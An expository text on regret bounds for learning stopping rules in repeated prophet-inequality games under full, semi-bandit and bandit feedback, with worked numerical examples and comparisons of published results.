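A gambler who plays only one sequence must pass up rewards in it to learn about the distributions. If she plays the same game repeatedly, each round gives her samples for later ones. For example, a trader who sells one cheese a day to a stream of customers can use last week's sales to set today's prices.

Suppose she plays T rounds. Each round is a sequence of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, drawn afresh from the same n distributions in the same order. She doesn't know the distributions and may change her stopping rule after every round.

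### Regret and its benchmark

In repeated games, researchers usually compare the gambler with the best online policy for the true distributions rather than with the prophet. If this policy earns an expected reward of V per round, the gambler's regret over T rounds is T·V minus her expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, her average shortfall per round tends to zero.

In general, the gambler's average reward per round cannot be guaranteed to approach the prophet's, however much the gambler learns. Take the instance with a sure reward followed by a rare jackpot, where the sure reward is worth 0.01 and the jackpot is worth 1 and appears in 1% of rounds. The best online policy earns 0.01 per round on average and the prophet earns 0.0199, so the prophet's expected lead after 10,000 rounds is 99.

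Gatmiry, Kesselheim and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bandit Algorithms for Prophet Inequality and Pandora's Box* that there is more to learn even though one sample from each distribution already guarantees half of the prophet's expected reward. The single-sample rule ends with nothing in half of all rounds, so if all rewards are close to 1, its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000.

A regret bound also gives an average competitive ratio. Dividing the gambler's total by the prophet's total, T·E[M], gives

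V/E[M] - regret/(T·E[M]).

The first term is at least 1/2 for any distributions and at least 0.745 for i.i.d. rewards. If regret grows like √T, the second term shrinks like 1/√T. With T = 10,000, a regret of 200 and E[M] = 0.8, the second term is 0.025, so she averages at least 47.5% of the prophet's reward, or 72% if the rewards are i.i.d. If E[M] is 0.02 and the regret is the same, the second term is 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee her any reward.

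### When the gambler sees every past reward

With full feedback, the gambler sees all n rewards after each round, including those that came after she stopped. So before round t, she has t-1 samples from each distribution.

*Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* (Jin, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the method that Guo and colleagues used, which is backward induction on the empirical distributions formed from m samples of each distribution.

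With probability at least 1-δ, this policy earns at most

10·ln(2e/δ)/√m

less than the best one. (The theorem claims half this loss, but the printed proof gives the figure above.) For an error of ε, she thus needs on the order of 1/ε² samples per distribution, whatever n is. The earlier bound was about n/ε².

The improvement comes from errors cancelling. Each step of the plan has an error because the samples of one reward may be too high or too low. With m = 10,000 samples of each reward, a single error is typically at most 0.005, but 100 of them could add up to 0.5 if they all had the same sign. Jin and colleagues show that the loss is at most twice the largest running total of these errors, where positive and negative errors offset each other. The variance of each error is at most 1/m times the average surplus of that reward over the planned value of continuing. These surpluses add up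 to about the planned value of the whole game, which is at most 1. The variance of the total is therefore at most about 1/m, so its typical size is at most about 0.01.

This result depends on the gambler's objective. Jin and colleagues show that a seller maximizing revenue rather than the buyer's value needs about n/ε² samples from each distribution. To maximize value, she sets her threshold equal to the value of continuing, so she loses little from a wrong decision near the threshold. The price that maximizes revenue is higher than the value of continuing, so if she misses a sale by a cent, she loses the whole difference between that price and the value of continuing.

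### Adding up the errors over 10,000 rounds

If the gambler's average loss in round t is at most c/√t, her regret is at most

c·(1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√T) ≤ 2c√T.

For T = 10,000 and c = 1, the sum is 199, or 0.02 per round.

The proven constant is much larger. Averaging the bound of Jin and colleagues over all values of δ gives an average loss of at most about 27/√m. This exceeds 1, the most she can lose in a round, for the first 725 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on her total loss is about 4,700, or 0.47 per round, which is a weak guarantee. Over a million rounds, it falls to about 0.05 per round.

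On many distributions she does far better. For example, if there are two rewards, both uniform between 0 and 1, she uses the average of the second reward's samples as her threshold. After m samples, her average loss in the next round is 1/(24m), which adds up to less than 1 over 10,000 rounds.

The game is hard to learn when two choices are almost equally good. Suppose the first reward is always 0.5 and the second is 1 with probability either 0.49 or 0.51, and otherwise 0. A wrong choice lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, but finding out which choice is wrong takes thousands of rounds. A gambler who chooses based on the average second reward so far loses about 11.5 over 10,000 rounds. With four times as many rounds and half the gap, she loses twice as much, so the loss grows on the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid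 this rate, even with full feedback, and Harada and colleagues prove the same for two i.i.d. rewards.

The distributions must also stay the same from round to round. Gatmiry and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose new rewards in every round, regret against the best fixed list of thresholds can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even with full feedback.

### When the gambler sees only what she accepts

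A trader who sells her cheese at noon doesn't learn what the afternoon's customers would have paid. If an assistant runs the stall, she may learn only how much the buyer valued the cheese. Gatmiry and colleagues study this most limited form of feedback, in which the gambler sees the value of the reward she accepts but not its position or any other reward.

She could spend some rounds only on collecting samples and then commit to a policy. If k such rounds cost up to 1 each and leave an error of 1/√k, her regret is about

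k + T/√k.

For T = 10,000, the best choice is k ≈ 292, and the regret is about 877 instead of 200. In general, this method's regret is on the order of T^(2/3), because she earns little in the rounds she uses for learning and doesn't improve her estimate in the later rounds.

The algorithm of Gatmiry and colleagues learns from policies that are already nearly optimal. With two rewards, the best threshold for the first is τ*, the mean of the second. The gambler keeps an interval from ℓ to u that contains τ*, and alternates between blocks of rounds with threshold ℓ and blocks with threshold u. The two thresholds lead to different decisions only when the first reward lies between them. Let p be the probability of this, and a the average first reward when it happens. With u she then gets the second reward, and with ℓ she gets the first, so the difference in average reward is

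R(u) - R(ℓ) = p·(τ* - a).

Suppose ℓ = 0.45, u = 0.55, p = 0.1 and a = 0.5. If threshold u earns 0.002 less per round than ℓ, then τ*, the mean of the second reward, is 0.48. The player learns this mean without knowing which rewards she received.

If p is tiny, this tells her little about τ*, but she hardly needs to know τ*, because any threshold τ in the interval loses at most p·|τ - τ*| per round. She estimates this product, so the interval may stay wide as long as every threshold in it is nearly optimal.

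She does need rough estimates of p and a, so she starts by always accepting the first reward for about √T·ln T rounds and always rejecting it for the same number of rounds. For T = 10,000, she then knows the distribution of the first reward to within 0.1 and has an interval of length at most 0.1. Errors in the distribution are multiplied by the length of the interval, so they change the estimated loss by only about 0.01, or 1/√T.

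She then works in phases. In a phase with target error ε, she plays each end of the interval for about (ln T)/ε² rounds, discards the thresholds whose estimated loss is too high, and halves ε. A phase adds about ε of regret per round, or (ln T)/ε in total, so the regret per phase doubles each time. She stops refining when ε reaches about (ln T)/√T, and her total regret is on the order of √T·ln T.

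With n rewards, she refines one interval at a time, from the last reward to the first. For the earlier rewards she uses the highest thresholds in their intervals, because these give her the best chance of reaching the one she is studying. The thresholds for later rewards are not yet exact, so she leaves some slack for later improvements. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a regret of order

n³·√T·ln T.

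They did not try to reduce the factor n³, which is large. In their example, a trader sells cheese to eight customers a day for a year. Even without constants and logarithms, n³√T is smaller than T only after 8⁶ = 262,144 days, or about 718 years.

### Optimism about rewards she rarely sees

The gambler can do much better if she also sees the rewards she rejects. In this model, called semi-bandit feedback, she sees every reward up to and including the one she accepts, and none after it. *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret of order √(nT), up to logarithms.

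Their gambler plans by backward induction, using distributions that are deliberately too good. If she has seldom reached the last few rewards, she assumes that they may be high. This raises her estimate of the value of continuing, so she rejects more of the early rewards and gets to see the late ones. Better distributions can't lower the value of the best policy, so she expects to earn at least V from her plan. If she earns less than V on average, she must be overestimating some reward that she has a real chance of reaching, and she corrects the error as she observes that reward in later games.

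How she adds optimism matters. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2023), in *Semi-Bandit Learning for Monotone Stochastic Optimization*, move a probability of about 1/√m to the highest possible value, where m is the number of times she has seen the reward. With 100 rewards and m = 10,000, each reward gets an extra 1% chance of being worth 1. The plan then promises at least one such reward in 63% of rounds, even if none exists. Liu and colleagues lower the estimated probability F that a reward is at most x to

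F - √(2F(1-F)·L/m) - L/m,

where L is a logarithmic factor. The middle term is small where F is close to 1, so the plan invents far fewer very high rewards. Leaving out logarithms, the extra chance of a 1 is now 1/m, or 0.01% per reward and 1% per round.

The earlier method has a regret bound of order n√T. Hu and Ghuge (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, show that the algorithm itself can have regret this large. On certain prophet games with T of order n², its version for continuous distributions has regret proportional to T. At that length, a shift of 1/√T for each of the n rewards adds a total of about one imaginary top reward per round.

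To see where √(nT) comes from, let Q_i be the probability that the gambler reaches reward i in a given round, and m_i the number of times she has seen it. Liu and colleagues bound her loss in that round by about

√(Q_1/m_1 + ... + Q_n/m_n).

A reward that she rarely reaches may have a large error, but its small Q_i limits the effect of that error. Over all rounds, the terms for one reward add up to about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is at most about ln T. The terms for all n rewards then add up to at most about n·ln T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the T square roots add up to at most √(T·n·ln T).

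The table compares the bounds without constants and logarithms.

| What the gambler sees after a round | Order of regret | Value for n = 8 and T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All n rewards | √T | 1,000 |
| Rewards up to the one she accepts | √(nT) | 2,828 |
| Only the value of the accepted reward | n³√T | 512,000 |

In October 2026, Hu and Ghuge extended the √(nT) bound to every problem with the strong monotonicity property that Guo and colleagues used. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2026) independently did the same that month in *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems*. Both pairs call the rate optimal, but Hu and Ghuge's lower bound comes from a revenue problem, and Zhuo and Nagarajan's comes from the multi-armed bandit problem. For the prophet game itself, the lower bounds of Gatmiry and colleagues and of Harada and colleagues are only of order √T, so the factor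 √n may be unnecessary, as it is with full feedback.

### Rewards that change with visible features

Liu and colleagues also let the distributions change from round to round. Before each round, the gambler sees d features for every reward. Each reward's mean is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights specific to its position, and the actual reward is this mean plus random noise. Unlike in Kim and Perchet's model, she collects the noise as part of the reward, so she must learn its distribution as well as the weights.

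Old rewards are no longer samples of today's reward, but she can convert them by adjusting for the change in the estimated mean. If a past reward was 0.6 when its estimated mean was 0.5, and today's estimated mean is 0.7, the same noise would give 0.8 today. To keep her plan optimistic when both estimates may be off by 0.05, she subtracts the lowest plausible old mean, 0.45, and adds the highest plausible new one, 0.75, which gives 0.9. Her regret against the best policy for each round's distributions is of order nd√T, up to logarithms. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the factor n is unavoidable here because every position has its own noise distribution.

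### A guarantee in every round

Low regret limits the gambler's total loss, but it allows her to do very badly in some rounds, especially early ones. Harada and colleagues ask whether she can also match a safe rule in every round. The safe rule, or baseline, can be any rule that uses samples, such as the largest-sample threshold, which has a guarantee of 1/2.

Their algorithm needs full feedback. For an initial stretch of about √(nT) rounds, the gambler plays the baseline. After that, she prepares for each round as follows:

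1. She divides the past rounds into an earlier and a later half.
2. From the earlier half, she builds both the baseline and a learned policy, the list of thresholds that would have earned the most in those rounds.
3. She calculates what each of them would have earned on average in the later half.
4. She plays the learned policy if it leads by at least 2ε, and otherwise the baseline.

The margin ε is large enough that, with high probability, both test averages are within ε of the true averages and the learned policy is within ε of the best one. If the learned policy's measured lead is 2ε, its true average is then at least as high as the baseline's. If the measured lead is smaller, the baseline is at most 5ε below the best policy, so playing it loses little reward. The test must use separate rounds because a policy looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.

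In round t, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1 - 2/t^n, and the regret is of order √(nT·ln T). Using the result of Jin and colleagues, Harada and colleagues reduce the regret to order √T·ln T, but the guaranteed probability falls to 1 - 2/t.

| Order and distributions | Ratio in round 1 | Ratio in round 2 | Ratio from round 3, with high probability |
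|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, different distributions | 1/n | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random order, different distributions | 1/e | 1/2 | 0.688 minus order t^(-1/5) |
| I.i.d. | 1/e | 1-1/e | 0.745 minus order 1/t |

Two of the round 2 entries could be higher, since any sample-based rule can serve as the baseline. The random choice among window rules would give 0.635 in random order, and the best waiting times would give 0.671 for long i.i.d. sequences.

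Harada and colleagues also show that the conditions are hard to relax. With semi-bandit feedback, reliably matching some baselines in every round forces regret of at least order T/ln T. To learn about late rewards, she must sometimes reject an early one that the baseline would accept, without knowing whether this will increase her reward. With full feedback she can learn without taking that risk, but if she insists on matching the baseline with certainty, her regret can still grow in proportion to T, because any finite set of samples may be misleading. She also can't fix in advance how often to play the baseline, and has to decide from the test results.

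This safety requires a long wait. With the margin in the general theorem, 2ε falls below 1 only after about 11,600 rounds when n = 2, and after more than 800,000 when n = 100. Until then, no measured lead is large enough for her to switch. In a game of 10,000 rounds, she would play the baseline throughout and keep its guarantee, but gain nothing from what she learned about the best policy.
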